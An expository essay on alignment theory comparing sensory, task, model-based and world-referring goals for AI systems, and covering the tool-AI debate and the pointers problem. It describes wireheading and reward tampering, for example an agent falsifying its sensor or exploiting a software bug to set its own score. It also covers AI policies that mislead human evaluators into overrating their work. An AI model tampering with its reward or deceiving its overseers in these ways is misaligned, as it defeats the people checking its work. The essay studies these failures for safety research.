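# Do Capable AI Systems Need Goals About the World, or Only Goals Defined Over a Task?

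## What a goal can be defined over

In AI research, a goal is a rule that assigns values to outcomes. A system pursues the goal when it picks actions that it predicts will lead to outcomes with high values. Depending on their field, researchers call this rule a reward function, a utility function or an objective. The rule needs a domain, which is the set of things it assigns values to. A chess program's rule covers positions on a board, and a thermostat's covers temperature readings.

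A goal stated in ordinary language doesn't specify what it is defined over. *Using computers to find a cure*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives the example of "cure cancer". A general-purpose optimisation algorithm, however powerful, can't act on that instruction until someone supplies a formal description of a process and a formula for how good each of its results is. People disagree about how much that description should cover. Some would limit it to a bounded model of the task. Others reply that what people want concerns the world, or that general competence pushes systems toward goals about the world whatever their designers intend.

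### Four kinds of goal

Suppose a company gives an AI system the job of keeping cartons of books dry in a warehouse. The system controls the vents and dehumidifiers, and a humidity sensor hangs on a pillar. The company's engineers could define the system's goal in four broad ways.

They could score the system on the sensor, so that a lower humidity reading is better. This is a *sensory goal*, meaning that its value depends only on what the system observes. Goals defined over reward signals are also sensory, since a reward is another input to the system. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a closely parallel case, in which a sensor counts paperclips and sends the count to the input registers of the computer that runs the agent. The reward function reads the count from those registers, so paperclips affect the reward only as long as the sensor counts them correctly.

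The engineers could instead build a simulation of the warehouse, with air flow, weather and simulated cartons, and score vent settings by how dry the simulated cartons stay. This is a *task goal*, whose value depends on the states of a bounded model of a task. The model could also be a game board or a proof checker. The real cartons do not affect the score. Whether the winning settings work in the building depends on how well the simulation matches it, which the engineers, rather than the optimiser, are responsible for checking.

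A third option is to let the system learn its own model from months of readings, deliveries and weather, and to score each plan by how dry the model predicts the stock will be. The system then has a *model-based goal*. The learned model is a *world model*, a representation from which the system can predict how its environment will respond to its actions. The model will always be incomplete. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that a system that is part of its environment is smaller than that environment, so it cannot store an accurate copy of the whole.

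The warehouse has no sensors inside the cartons, so the model has to infer their dampness from the air, the weather and the time since delivery. Dampness is therefore a *latent variable*, a quantity that a model infers and does not observe directly. People's values also involve many latent variables. *the pointers problem distilled* gives the example of someone else's inner experience of happiness, which no instrument can measure directly.

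A model also has an *ontology*, the kinds of things and states it uses to describe its subject. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, treats a goal as a function on the states of an ontology, so if a system replaces its ontology, its goal may no longer have a clear meaning. If "dry" meant a certain humidity in each aisle, and the new model tracks water in cardboard fibres instead, the old goal has to be translated into the new terms. *Ontology identification* is the problem of keeping a goal tied to the same external facts through such changes.

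Finally, the goal could be that the stock is dry. A *world-referring goal* is met only if some condition outside the system holds, whatever the system believes or observes. Taylor et al. (2016) call these environmental goals, and give the example of a system that should make sure a person gets lunch, which it can't do by fooling a camera into registering a sandwich. The warehouse owner usually has this kind of goal, since customers buy the books and not the humidity readings. It is also the hardest kind to write down, partly because of the *pointers problem*, which is the problem of saying what, if anything, in the world or in another model corresponds to a latent variable in someone's model.

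### What a system does about error

Whatever goal the engineers have in mind, a computer has to calculate it from some representation, such as a voltage, a variable in a simulator or a probability, rather than from the cartons themselves. This is also true of goals that refer to the world. A system that pursues dry stock has to apply a formula to its estimate of dryness, just as a system with a model-based goal does. On an ordinary day, the two systems could run the same calculation and open the same vents.

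Systems with these two kinds of goal respond differently to error. Suppose some cartons arrive in plastic wrap and water condenses inside it. The model has no term for wrapping, so it predicts that the stock is dry. A goal computed from that model is then met even though the stock is wet, while a world-referring goal is not. A system with a world-referring goal therefore has reason to treat its estimate as evidence that could be wrong. It might occasionally open a carton, or treat a customer's complaint as information about the stock.

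The contrast is less sharp than it sounds. A system with a model-based goal will also buy a second sensor if its model includes the chance that the first one fails, because better information lets it choose plans that it predicts will keep the stock drier. The two kinds of goal really differ when the system faces errors that its model cannot yet represent. In those cases, having a goal about the world means being ready to revise the model and keep the same goal afterward.

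*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) shows how close the two kinds are. It gives a mathematical account of what it means for an observer to attribute goals and beliefs to a system. The observer describes an environment in which a success event may occur, and the system tries to maximise the probability that the event occurs at least once. The goal need not be sensory, because the system may never learn whether it has succeeded and may keep trying after it has. But the environment described is the one the observer takes the system to believe in, which may differ from the true one. In this report's terms, the goal is model-based, and its link to the actual world remains open.

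### A test

Because the calculations can look alike, better evidence comes from giving the system an easy way to corrupt its own sensor or estimate and seeing whether it counts the result as success. In the warehouse, this might be a bag of drying gel to tie around the sensor, or write access to the memory that holds the system's estimate of dampness. Using either would leave the stock damp.

| Goal | Gel around the sensor | Estimate overwritten with "dry" |
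|---|---|---|
| Sensory | Success | No effect, since the sensor still reads damp |
| Task | No effect on the simulated score | No effect on the simulated score |
| Model-based | Failure, if the model distinguishes the air in the bag from the stock | Depends on how the system uses its model |
| World-referring | Failure | Failure |

*Wireheading* is meeting a goal by changing the signal or estimate that measures it, instead of the thing measured. The word recalls experiments in which rats pressed a button that stimulated the pleasure centre of their brains, and forgot to eat and sleep. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways a system may do this. It may alter the program that turns information into reward, or it may falsify the information. The bag of gel is an example of the second, as is the paper's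 hypothetical self-driving car, which finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) gives a short proof that wireheading earns more than doing the task in one case. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are discounted by a factor γ per step. Ordinary task actions affect observations only by changing the state of the world, and they earn at most *r* per step, where *r* is below 1. A wireheading action acts on the observation channel itself and always earns 1. Wireheading forever is then worth 1/(1 − γ), while taking one task action first and acting optimally afterwards is worth at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − *r*, so every task action lowers the total reward the system can get.

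The result depends heavily on its assumptions. If drying the stock could also earn the full reward of 1, the guaranteed advantage would disappear. The proof also leaves out the effort that tampering takes. Taylor et al. similarly note that a system could in principle build itself a virtual reality in which lunch is always served, but that making a sandwich is probably easier. They expect the incentive for such a workaround to grow when the real task is very difficult.

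The entries for task goals also need a caveat, because a simulation runs on a physical computer and bugs in its software can break its boundary. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves inside the game. A capable agent could use this bug to set its own score. Such exploits are a form of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a task's measure in a way its designers did not intend.

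It also matters whether the goal concerns the model or the machine that runs it. In the discussion under *Using computers to find a cure*, the essay's author considers an AI meant to find a proof using resources from the outside world. If the goal is that a physical proof checker reports "valid", the obvious plan is to interfere with the checker. That plan wouldn't work if the goal were instead to find a text that the checker, as a fixed mathematical function, would accept.

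Even a system that leaves the sensor alone may do so for the wrong reason. Training could have taught it not to tamper with the sensor while it still pursues low readings. In a remark in *environmental goals*, an article about goals that concern causes rather than sense data, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests that the difference would show when someone else interferes with the sensor. If a member of staff ties the bag around it, a system whose goal concerns the stock has a reason to remove the bag or discount the reading. A system that has learned only a ban on tampering may carry on as though the warehouse were dry.

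### Two readings of "internal goal"

The table leaves one entry open because people use "internal goal" in two senses. In the first, the goal evaluates outcomes predicted within a representation. The system considers a plan, its model predicts the condition of the cartons, and a formula scores that condition. In the second, the goal is to make the representation read a certain way, so the score is the number that will be stored as the estimate tomorrow.

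Suppose a system considers a plan to overwrite its estimate with "dry". A system of the first sort uses its present model to predict that the cartons will stay damp even though the estimate in memory will be "dry". It scores the damp cartons and rejects the plan. A system of the second sort scores the estimate, so it gives the plan a perfect score.

Everitt and colleagues draw a closely related distinction between two objectives that differ by one subscript. Sₜ is the state of the world at a future time *t*, and Θₜ represents the settings of the reward function at that time. A standard reinforcement learning agent, which learns to maximise a reward signal, picks actions to maximise the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ). Since its actions can affect Θₜ, it may gain by changing the reward function. In an alternative they trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, the agent scores simulated futures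 with the current settings, Θₖ, and maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ). The agent cannot influence Θₖ, because those settings were in place before it acted.

Demski and Garrabrant describe the same idea with a box that issues rewards. An agent whose goal is high output from the box has a motive to hack it. If the agent instead uses the box to evaluate the expected outcomes of its plans, the box also evaluates the plan to hack it, and that plan scores badly. They add that someone still has to specify what the box should reward.

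Scoring predicted outcomes is not enough, though, because the formula may still take the wrong input. *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes a system that learns from examples to recognise successful bridge-building. If the recogniser works on camera images, the system can score well by playing a video of a bridge being built, even if it judges every plan with its current recogniser, because the video will produce the right images. If the recogniser works on the states of a learned physical model, there is reason to hope it will reject the video, because the predicted state contains no bridge.

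Every implemented goal is internal, in the sense that the machine computes it from something inside itself. This doesn't mean that every capable system will try to fool itself. But a system that scores predicted outcomes may still fail to achieve what its designers wanted, because its predictions or its scoring formula can be wrong.

### Three claims about task goals

The case for stopping at task goals consists of three claims, and any of them could be true without the others.

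Task goals are easier to define than goals about the world. An engineer can define "dry" far more easily over the variables of a simulation than over everything that can happen to a real carton. Searching for a solution also takes less computation. *Using computers to find a cure* argues that restricting the model speeds up an AI enormously.

Another claim is that task goals are safer. The same author argues that a restricted model removes most of the unwanted exploration, and a search over vent settings contains no plan to bag the sensor or lock out the staff. But safety also depends on what happens to the output. A manager might read the proposed settings and decide whether to use them. If the system instead observes, updates its model and acts repeatedly without anyone approving each step, it runs in a *closed loop*. An optimiser with a task goal can run in a closed loop, and a system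 with a world-referring goal can be limited to giving advice, so the kind of goal alone does not determine how safe a system is.

The strongest claim is that systems can be capable with only goals defined over a task. This claim allows that they may need extensive knowledge of the world. A system might need a rich world model to perform well, and use it only to score highly on a bounded task. Evidence that competence requires knowledge of the world would therefore not show, without further argument, that it requires goals about the world.

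## The case for goals defined over a model of the task

A route planner needs only a road network and a value, such as travel time, for each stretch of road. People who think that capable AI systems need only task goals expect the same approach to work on much harder problems. *Using computers to find a cure* describes how this would work for cancer.

### Searching for a drug

The programmers start with a biochemical model of human cells and cancer cells. The model has to be crude, because they don't have nearly enough computing power to simulate all the chemistry in a cell. They let the optimiser vary only the chemicals that enter the model. Then they write a formula that scores the result. The essay suggests multiplying the fraction of cancer cells that a drug strongly disrupts by the fraction of healthy cells that it doesn't.

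Suppose drug A disrupts 95% of the cancer cells and spares 90% of the healthy ones, while drug B disrupts 99% and spares 80%.

| Candidate | Cancer cells disrupted | Healthy cells spared | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.855 |
| Drug B | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.792 |
| A poison that disrupts every cell | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Water | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The optimiser returns drug A. Drug B would have to spare more than about 86.4% of healthy cells to beat it. If the programmers had averaged the fractions instead of multiplying them, the poison would score 0.5 and beat a mild drug that disrupted 10% of cancer cells and spared 85% of healthy ones.

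Discussions of AI risk often feature a machine that cures cancer by killing everyone. In this model of the task, a drug that kills every cell scores zero. No setting of the optimiser's parameters describes any other way of killing everyone, because the model contains cells and chemicals but no reservoirs, hospitals or governments. The optimiser therefore never considers such plans. A ban, by contrast, works only if somebody thinks of the bad plan in advance.

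The search can still return a bad drug. The formula treats all healthy cells alike, so drug A wins even if the tenth it harms includes the cells that set the heart's rhythm. The formula also ignores what happens after the drug acts. Drug A leaves five times as many cancer cells working as drug B does, and an oncologist might give that more weight than the formula does. The essay acknowledges that the software can produce unexpected results. But these mistakes produce a disappointing chemical, which laboratory tests and clinical trials have a good chance of catching.

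### The four premises

The essay and its author's replies to commenters contain a general argument with four premises:

1. *Cost.* A bounded model is cheaper to search than a model of the world.
2. *Safety.* A bounded model excludes unwanted plans by leaving out what they would need.
3. *Safety, and partly cost.* People can inspect the model and correct the goal before anything happens outside it.
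4. *Capability.* An agent that pursued its own goals in the world would only reassemble problem-solving components that people can already use separately.

Some arithmetic shows why the first premise is plausible. Suppose chemists want the best three-compound combination from a library of 1,000 compounds. They have about 166 million to choose from. If the optimiser must also make ten yes-or-no choices about the outside world, such as whether to buy a rival laboratory, the number of candidates is multiplied by 1,024, to about 170 billion. Each candidate also takes longer to score, because the program has to predict how people will react. Practical algorithms don't try every candidate, but they still gain from leaving out choices that don't affect the answer.

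The second premise relies on the same omission, and the author calls the two effects intrinsically related. This is probably the argument's most attractive feature. Safety measures usually have drawbacks, but here a programmer who only wants a faster search has a reason to adopt one.

The author's first example is the Terminator films, where the AI's problem domain explicitly included the world's nuclear arsenal, so the danger came from what the designers put in. The second is the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into them. A working programmer would more likely write a function that counts paperclips in a rough simulator of Newtonian physics, where wire comes off an endless simulated spool and a paperclip is easy to define as a piece of wire with a certain shape. The optimiser would then look for movements that bend the wire using little electricity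 and few expensive machines.

However, the two premises work together only while the parts of the world left out of the model don't affect the result. A drug may work on cells but fail in a patient because the liver destroys it within minutes. A useful model therefore has to include more of the world, and each addition gives the optimiser more options. The author suggests running separate searches, for instance one for the drug and another for a way to manufacture it, with people carrying the results from one search to the next.

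The essay suggests that programmers could use the optimiser to build the biochemical model by searching for good settings for a chemistry package. To make the model open to inspection, they could require the package to accept only models with a spatial layout that a person can draw and look at. When a commenter assumed that people could inspect only models they had made by hand, the author replied that people can look inside any competent model of physics by putting a virtual camera in it. The programmers could watch what drug A does to heart cells, change the formula and run the search again. They might still not understand what they saw, because a camera would show a molecule binding to a protein but not what ten years of that binding would do to an immune system.

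The claim that systems need only task goals depends most on the fourth premise. The author imagines that a child who will grow up perfectly selfish, with an IQ of exactly 100, is born into a society of trained specialists. Nobody has reason to worry about the child. Similarly, an agent with goals about the world would need one component to build models and another to search them. Engineers would already be using both to work on curing diseases and improving algorithms, and the author expects that connecting them in a closed loop would add no new problem-solving ability.

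One commenter objected that curing cancer requires inventing hypotheses, whereas optimisers only choose among ones they already have. If programmers define the set of candidates too narrowly, it won't include the cure, and if they define it too broadly, the search will never find the cure. The author replied that looking for explanations that fit the data is itself an optimisation problem, and pointed to evolution, a messy optimiser that has given whales a far lower cancer rate per cell than humans. The commenter answered that mutation and sexual reproduction generate evolution's candidates, and that neither is an optimiser.

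They also disagreed about the structure of proteins. The commenter thought science hadn't figured it out, while the author thought the physics was known and only the computation was too demanding. DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold later made great progress on this bounded problem. But AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had measured, so the commenter was partly right about the need for knowledge.

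The fourth premise is still the weakest. In the drug example, people choose what to model, notice that the liver is missing and decide what to search for next. A system that could do all this itself would have an ability that neither the model-builder nor the optimiser has alone. The premise is much easier to accept if "capable" describes the software together with the people using it.

### Tool AI

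Holden Karnofsky made a related case in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012). He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and was criticising the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the risks of AI. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the idea to a 2011 discussion between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn.

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by factors such as distance and traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. In Karnofsky's description, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action, A, would maximise some parameter, P, given a data set. The agent then carries out A, while the tool explains A to the user, along with its likely effects and other actions that scored well. If programmers can separate the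 calculation from the step that follows, they can choose whether the program carries out A or explains it. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive anyone, since it isn't instructed to maximise P in the world.

Yudkowsky had argued that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals, because it must choose what information to acquire and which of many possible answers to give. Karnofsky replied that ordinary software already runs powerful searches as a tool. Both can be right, because a search needs a criterion for scoring its options, and a goal defined over the task supplies one.

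Karnofsky also answered the objection that a tool would have to act to gather data. He said a tool would treat its data set as fixed, and if more data would help, it could recommend collecting some and explain why. He also disagreed with the claim that an AI able to improve itself would inevitably become an agent, because he thought a self-improvement process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool.

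Google Maps also has a task goal, but a tool could instead rank plans by their effects on the entire world. One commenter on Karnofsky's argument noticed that its prediction step is ambiguous. The program might predict what would happen if people carried out action A, or what would happen if the program *recommended* A. On the second reading, the recommendation itself has consequences, so a misleading one could score well. A model that contains only cells and chemicals can't represent the recommendation, so Karnofsky's proposal is safer when the tool's model is also bounded.

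### From games to theorems

Game-playing programs are the best-known evidence that AI systems can achieve a lot with only task goals. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021), AI researcher Richard Ngo observes that AI repeatedly met "grand challenges" with much less generality than people had expected. People once saw chess as the pinnacle of human reasoning, yet the algorithm that mastered it is essentially useless for real-world tasks. Go required more flexible learning, but the resulting strategies didn't generalise to anything else. Ngo says the same of protein folding and the video games StarCraft and DOTA. He expected the trend to last until after AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of scientific research.

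Yudkowsky commented that an AI might well prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, "before the world ends", but designing molecular machines seemed to him a different order of problem. Proving a theorem is a bounded task, since a computer can check every step of a formal proof. Success shows how far a system can get on a checkable task. It doesn't by itself support Ngo's prediction that systems far from general intelligence will be the ones to prove theorems, because a general-purpose model can work on proofs too.

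### Could narrow systems do decisive work?

Even a very good theorem-prover might not change much outside mathematics. When Ngo and Yudkowsky debated the question in September 2021, they focused on work that could decide how the arrival of advanced AI turns out. Yudkowsky expected that once dangerously superhuman AI became possible, only a few groups would have it for the first three months to two years. Someone would have to use that time to stop everyone else from destroying the world with it. People in the field call this a *pivotal act*.

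Ngo gave the example of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. An AI might do this research much faster than humans can, and Ngo saw it as mostly a matter of solving intellectual problems rather than achieving outcomes in the world. Ngo's clearer example was an AI trained on mathematics, which could become far better than any human at proving theorems without having goals about real-world outcomes.

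Yudkowsky conceded that a system combining a huge number of memorised, fairly shallow proof patterns with a deep search might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach without becoming dangerous. He would have switched to that line of research at once if a machine-readable proof could save the world.

Yudkowsky thought alignment research looked much harder. A computer can check a formal proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific result. A scientist also has to model the real world to form hypotheses about it. Designing an experiment is a kind of planning, because the scientist searches for a set-up whose outcome will distinguish between hypotheses.

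Ngo thought that a system could have these abilities to a limited degree. If its training had never rewarded long-term memory, for example, it might run good experiments for a few days but lose track of what it was doing after a month. Ngo's evidence was GPT-3, a 2020 language model that could do many reasoning tasks but had little ability to pursue goals. The example is now dated because developers have since trained language models to work as agents on long tasks. This fits Ngo's view that such abilities depend on training, but it also shows that developers soon add them.

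Yudkowsky replied that a system that learns one ability also gains related ones. A system trained to drive red cars superbly will also be able to drive blue ones, and whatever a system learned in order to do excellent research might also help it manipulate people. This objection applies mainly to systems that learn their own general methods. It is much weaker against the drug search, where programmers wrote the model and the optimiser only adjusts chemicals. The objection also concerns what a system *could* do. Yudkowsky agreed that a system might drive red cars without ever driving a blue one, but he still thought building it was dangerous.

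Ngo then described a planner that only ever receives hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky accepted that the idea was coherent and that such a planner might be noticeably less dangerous. But if someone fed it a description of the actual world as its next hypothetical, it would produce dangerous plans without any change inside it. This is the most important point in the exchange for the case for task goals, because it means that the safety comes from the boundary of the model and lasts only as long as people keep that boundary in place. *Using computers to find a cure* suggests that limited computing power would help, since a model of everything takes so much computation to search. That protection gets weaker as computers and algorithms improve.

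In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether narrow systems would become good enough at research to matter. Ngo expected these systems to become better at research than people of low intelligence before anyone built a fully general AI. Since such people are still general intelligences, with brains very similar to Einstein's, he thought it would be a strange coincidence if narrow systems stopped improving in the small gap between those people and Einstein. Yudkowsky expected narrow systems to stop below that gap, which would require no such coincidence. He did not think a system that rearranged scientific sentences into plausible paragraphs was doing science yet.

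The AI researcher Rohin Shah summarised the debate in November 2021, and the Alignment Newsletter (2022) published a revised version. When Shah and Yudkowsky discussed the draft, Yudkowsky rejected Shah's suggestion that narrow systems could plausibly do better alignment research than humans and remain safe. He argued that such systems are dangerous because the work is powerful, however narrowly they do it, and he compared asking for weak systems that do world-saving work to asking for "nonwet water". Ngo objected to a different claim in the draft, that narrow systems could save the world but not destroy it, because people would carry out only the good plans. He thought plenty of people would be willing to carry out the destructive ones.

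Yudkowsky also pressed for concrete examples, because "AI that helps with alignment" can mean very different things. It could mean a superhuman system that hands over the finished theory, which he thought would be powerful and deadly, or a system that helps with literature reviews, which he thought would be safe but make little difference. Shah had in mind systems that know a great deal about how the activity inside a neural network relates to human concepts, and thought this might be possible without much generality or long-term planning. Yudkowsky doubted that this would be enough, because developers might use better tools for reading networks to discover that a system was planning to kill people and still have no way to change it. Shah answered that they could use the same knowledge to change the system through adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a system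 misbehave and then train it on them.

Shah argued that each of these approaches raises the level of intelligence at which AI becomes catastrophic, but didn't claim that any of them solves the problem. For example, if a system only states its plans, a plan can cause extinction only if it is too complicated for the people carrying it out to see where it leads. Shah thought there was a fair chance that this would keep people safe until AI was capable enough for a pivotal act. Shah also expected AI to improve gradually, as its rules of thumb became less shallow, and thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change.

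## The case for goals that refer to the world

The oncologist who orders the drug search cares about patients, but the search's model contains only cells and chemicals. If most of what people care about lies outside their task models in this way, a system that really served them would seem to need a goal about the world. *The Pointers Problem* (2020), by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, makes a careful argument from this starting point. Wentworth thought that an AI should optimise the things people value rather than their estimates of those things, but that nobody could yet explain what this meant.

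### A person with a model

Wentworth treats a person as an ideal decision-maker with a causal model, which is a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Let X stand for all the variables together, and A for the one that describes the person's own action. A utility function, *u*(X), scores every way the variables could turn out. The person chooses the action *a* that maximises

E[*u*(X) | do(A = *a*)]

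The "do" means the person works out what would follow from setting A to *a*, rather than what they could infer from seeing A take that value. Open umbrellas are evidence of rain, but opening one doesn't make it rain. E is an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities the person's own model gives them, so the whole calculation happens inside that model.

A person doesn't need to work out the value of every variable in such a model, which would be impossible. If *u* is a sum, f(X₁) + f(X₂) + …, and a decision affects only X₃, the person can compare f(X₃) under each option and ignore the rest. Someone can therefore value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about them, because the stranger's happiness is a term in the sum that none of the person's choices predictably changes.

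People mostly value things they infer, such as trees and other people, so most of the variables in their utility functions are latent. Eyes register light, and a person infers trees, cars and other people from it. This inference has limits, since even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video.

Some human values seem to concern the actual world. People want their friends to be happy, not just to look happy. In a review of his own essay, Wentworth imagined a customer paying someone to etch the customer's name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. If a technician leaves the name off, the customer may never find out, but they still haven't got what they wanted.

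But the things people value are also parts of their models. People had values before anyone had heard of quantum fields, so *u* can't take a complete physical description of the world as its input. It takes high-level things such as friends and trees, and a person can be wrong about which of these exist. Wentworth gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for this person. Wentworth says that talk of values "actually being satisfied" is a type error, a programmer's term for giving a function the wrong kind of input.

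Solving the pointers problem requires saying which functions of which variables correspond to the things in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. There is probably no answer for ghosts and perpetual motion machines. "Tree" looks more promising, because examining one tree tells you about others, and even an alien could notice that pattern. (Whether learned concepts generally match patterns in the world is a separate dispute.) Wentworth argues that until someone solves the problem, it isn't clear what it would mean for an AI to learn human values. He compares it to learning to imitate a text-search program without access to any text.

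### Why asking people isn't enough

One response is to let people rank outcomes. An AI could show someone pictures from several possible worlds and learn from their choices. Suppose a world with a massacre scores 0 and a world without one scores 1. In world A, a massacre happens far from any reporter. The pictures show markets and beaches, so the viewer puts the chance of a massacre at 1%. World B has no massacre, but one picture shows soldiers in a street, so the viewer puts the chance at 10%.

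| | Viewer's expected utility | Actual utility |
|---|---|---|
| World A | 0.99 | 0 |
| World B | 0.90 | 1 |

The viewer prefers world A and has reasoned correctly from the pictures. An AI that learns from many such choices may conclude that people object only to massacres that appear in the news.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) formalises this failure for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare samples of a system's behaviour and training rewards what they prefer. If the evaluators see only part of what happens but the learning algorithm treats their feedback as if they saw everything, training maximises how good they *believe* the outcome is. The paper proves that a policy that is best by this measure, but not by the true one, must lead evaluators to overrate its work, go to wasteful lengths to impress them, or both. The two measures agree if the evaluators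 know the policy and the environment completely and reason perfectly, which the paper describes as unrealistic.

An AI could instead describe the actions open to it and let people rank those. This resembles the usual cure for wireheading, which is to evaluate plans and not signals. The quantity to maximise becomes E[*u*(X) | do(A_AI = *a*)], where A_AI is the AI's action. But the expectation still belongs to the person's model, because *u* has no definition anywhere else. Wentworth gives three reasons why it could go wrong:

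- People can't compute all the effects of an action.
- Their models may predict those effects badly even with unlimited time.
- The action may not fit into their models at all, as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted into a premodern thinker's.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) similarly argues that even if people could state their intentions precisely, an AI that cares about consequences would still need an accurate model of the setting it acts in. In the paper's hypothetical example, an AI invents the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Anyone who had to rank "publish it" against "keep it secret" that year would have been guessing.

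Watching what people do works no better. If someone can give one dollar to any of ten people and picks the third, an observer learns who came top and nothing about the order of the other nine. The choice also contains no information about people the giver can't affect. A reply in the comments under the essay takes this further. Let O stand for everything a person observes, and define a new utility function

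*u*′(O, A) = E[*u*(X) | O, A]

The function *u*′ averages out the latent variables, so it depends only on observations and actions. Someone who maximised *u*′ would behave exactly like someone who maximised *u*, so we can't tell from behaviour alone whether a person or a machine has a goal about hidden facts or only about what it sees and does. But this equivalence holds only for a fixed model. If the person learned that their friends had been faking happiness, the average would change, and someone who cared about the friends would act differently from someone still using the old *u*′.

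An AI may be able to learn people's values from more than their behaviour. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) observes that people value many things for the sake of other things, so an AI could infer some values from others. For example, someone who works overtime to pay for a child's school probably also cares about the child's health. Such inferences could fill many of the gaps that behaviour leaves, but they still require a model of what leads to what, and somebody has to decide whose model to use.

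Wentworth thinks that neither the human's model of the world nor the AI's is safe to use alone. Suppose a medieval physician asks an AI to balance a patient's humours, the four fluids that he believes govern health. If the AI plans with the physician's model, it may recommend bleeding the patient. If it plans with modern medicine, it predicts far better, but its model contains no humours to balance. The physician would probably accept a healthy patient instead. To know that, the AI would have to infer the value behind his stated goal, and "healthy" is a latent variable, as the humours are. Although designers can improve the AI's model with better engineering, they can't choose which model the physician uses.

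### Several problems under one name

Readers disagreed about what the problem was. In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), Abram Demski separated five related problems. They all stem from Goodhart's law, which here means that an approximate measure of human values is almost never good enough once something optimises it hard.

| Problem | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Amplified values | People can't inspect a whole world before judging it. What would it mean for them to judge better? |
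| Compressed pointers | Nobody can write out human values in full. What short instruction would lead a system to learn them? |
| Identifiability | Many sets of values fit the same behaviour. What picks out the right one? |
| Ontology mismatch | People value things that the AI's model may not contain. What should the AI do then? |
| Wireheading and manipulation | A system that is unsure of people's values may gain by making them easier to satisfy. What would stop it? |

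Demski thought Wentworth was mainly describing the ontology mismatch, with some of the amplification problem mixed in. The other problems can be just as serious. On identifiability, Demski cites Stuart Armstrong's result that even a preference for simple explanations can't rule out the opposite values. For example, a person who wants health and pursues it sensibly behaves just like one who wants illness and is very bad at getting it.

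Demski's main example is depression. Many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce each other, though people talk about it as a single hidden condition. An AI might model every symptom and every link between them but have no variable for depression. It could then fail by adopting the goal of convincing people that depression is cured, or by falling back on the cruder human concept and treating people badly as a result.

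Wentworth's approach was to look for the best translation between the two models. Demski objected that there may not be a good one, and suggested starting from what patients believe. Patients can come to believe that an expert's estimates of their depression are more accurate than their own, such as those of a psychiatrist who had won a Nobel Prize for a new theory of the illness. An AI would then use whatever models people believe track the things they care about. It must aim to match the truth rather than the patients' own estimates, or it would have a reason to fool them. In the comments, Wentworth was more optimistic about translation, expecting a general method to work in most cases and to report an error in the rest.

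A simpler objection to the ghost example was that if there are no ghosts, none of them is unhappy, so the AI can ignore them. Demski reworked the example in response. Suppose a society says people should be honest, work hard and not murder relatives because this pleases the ghosts of their ancestors. If its members learned that there are no ghosts, they might keep the rules, drop them all, or try to work out which ones they would have held anyway. They might not trust their first reaction, and an AI that only predicted that reaction would miss their doubts about it. One commenter replied that most of a person's motives don't depend on ghosts, so someone who stopped believing in them would still protect their family. That seems right for most real people, but it's less reassuring if an AI's model doesn't include happiness or persons, because many more values depend on those.

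The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing the essay, found the question important but not very new, since de Blanc had posed a similar one about a single agent that replaces its ontology. Kosoy thought the essay's main omission was that people learn, so their values have to make sense under many hypotheses about the world, not just one fixed model. In Kosoy's alternative, a reward function *r* applies to the states of a loose basic ontology. Each detailed hypothesis comes with a map, ι, from its states to the basic ones, so the reward for a detailed state *s* is *r*(ι(*s*)). A person could then be wrong about almost everything and still have well-defined values, as long as the truth fits the basic ontology.

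Another commenter doubted that people have a unique set of true values to point to. The comparison was with π, which has no true fraction, only approximations such as 22/7, which is easy to remember, and 355/113, which is closer. Wentworth answered with the example of a robot that has a utility function in its code. Observers might describe the robot's circuits in several ways and credit it with several goals, but "the function I wrote" still refers to one thing. The reply works for the robot because somebody wrote its function down, which nobody has done for a person.

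Perhaps the most important objection was that the essay confuses whether a concept refers to anything real with whether an agent cares about what it refers to. A child who believes in ghosts has a concept that refers to nothing real. An alien might talk to people until it understood human happiness perfectly and still not care about it. Wentworth replied that a pointer must not only show that a matching concept exists, but also specify what someone means well enough that designers could use it to get an AI to do what that person means.

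The growth of language models has made the distinction more important. A later commenter remarked that a language model asked to pass the butter knows you mean the butter on the table. Wentworth had already answered an earlier version of this objection. Suppose designers train an AI to maximise how often a person presses a button, and the person promises to press it in return for a fusion generator. The AI may know exactly what the person wants and still supply a design whose faults appear only after the person has pressed the button. Shared concepts are therefore good evidence that an AI *could* have a goal about butter or generators, but not that it has one. *The Open Problems of the AI Alignment Field and Their Cruxes* (2026) still lists the pointers problem as open, and adds that the same difficulty affects designs in which an AI starts out unsure of a person's goals and learns them by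 cooperating.

### Leaving the pointing to people

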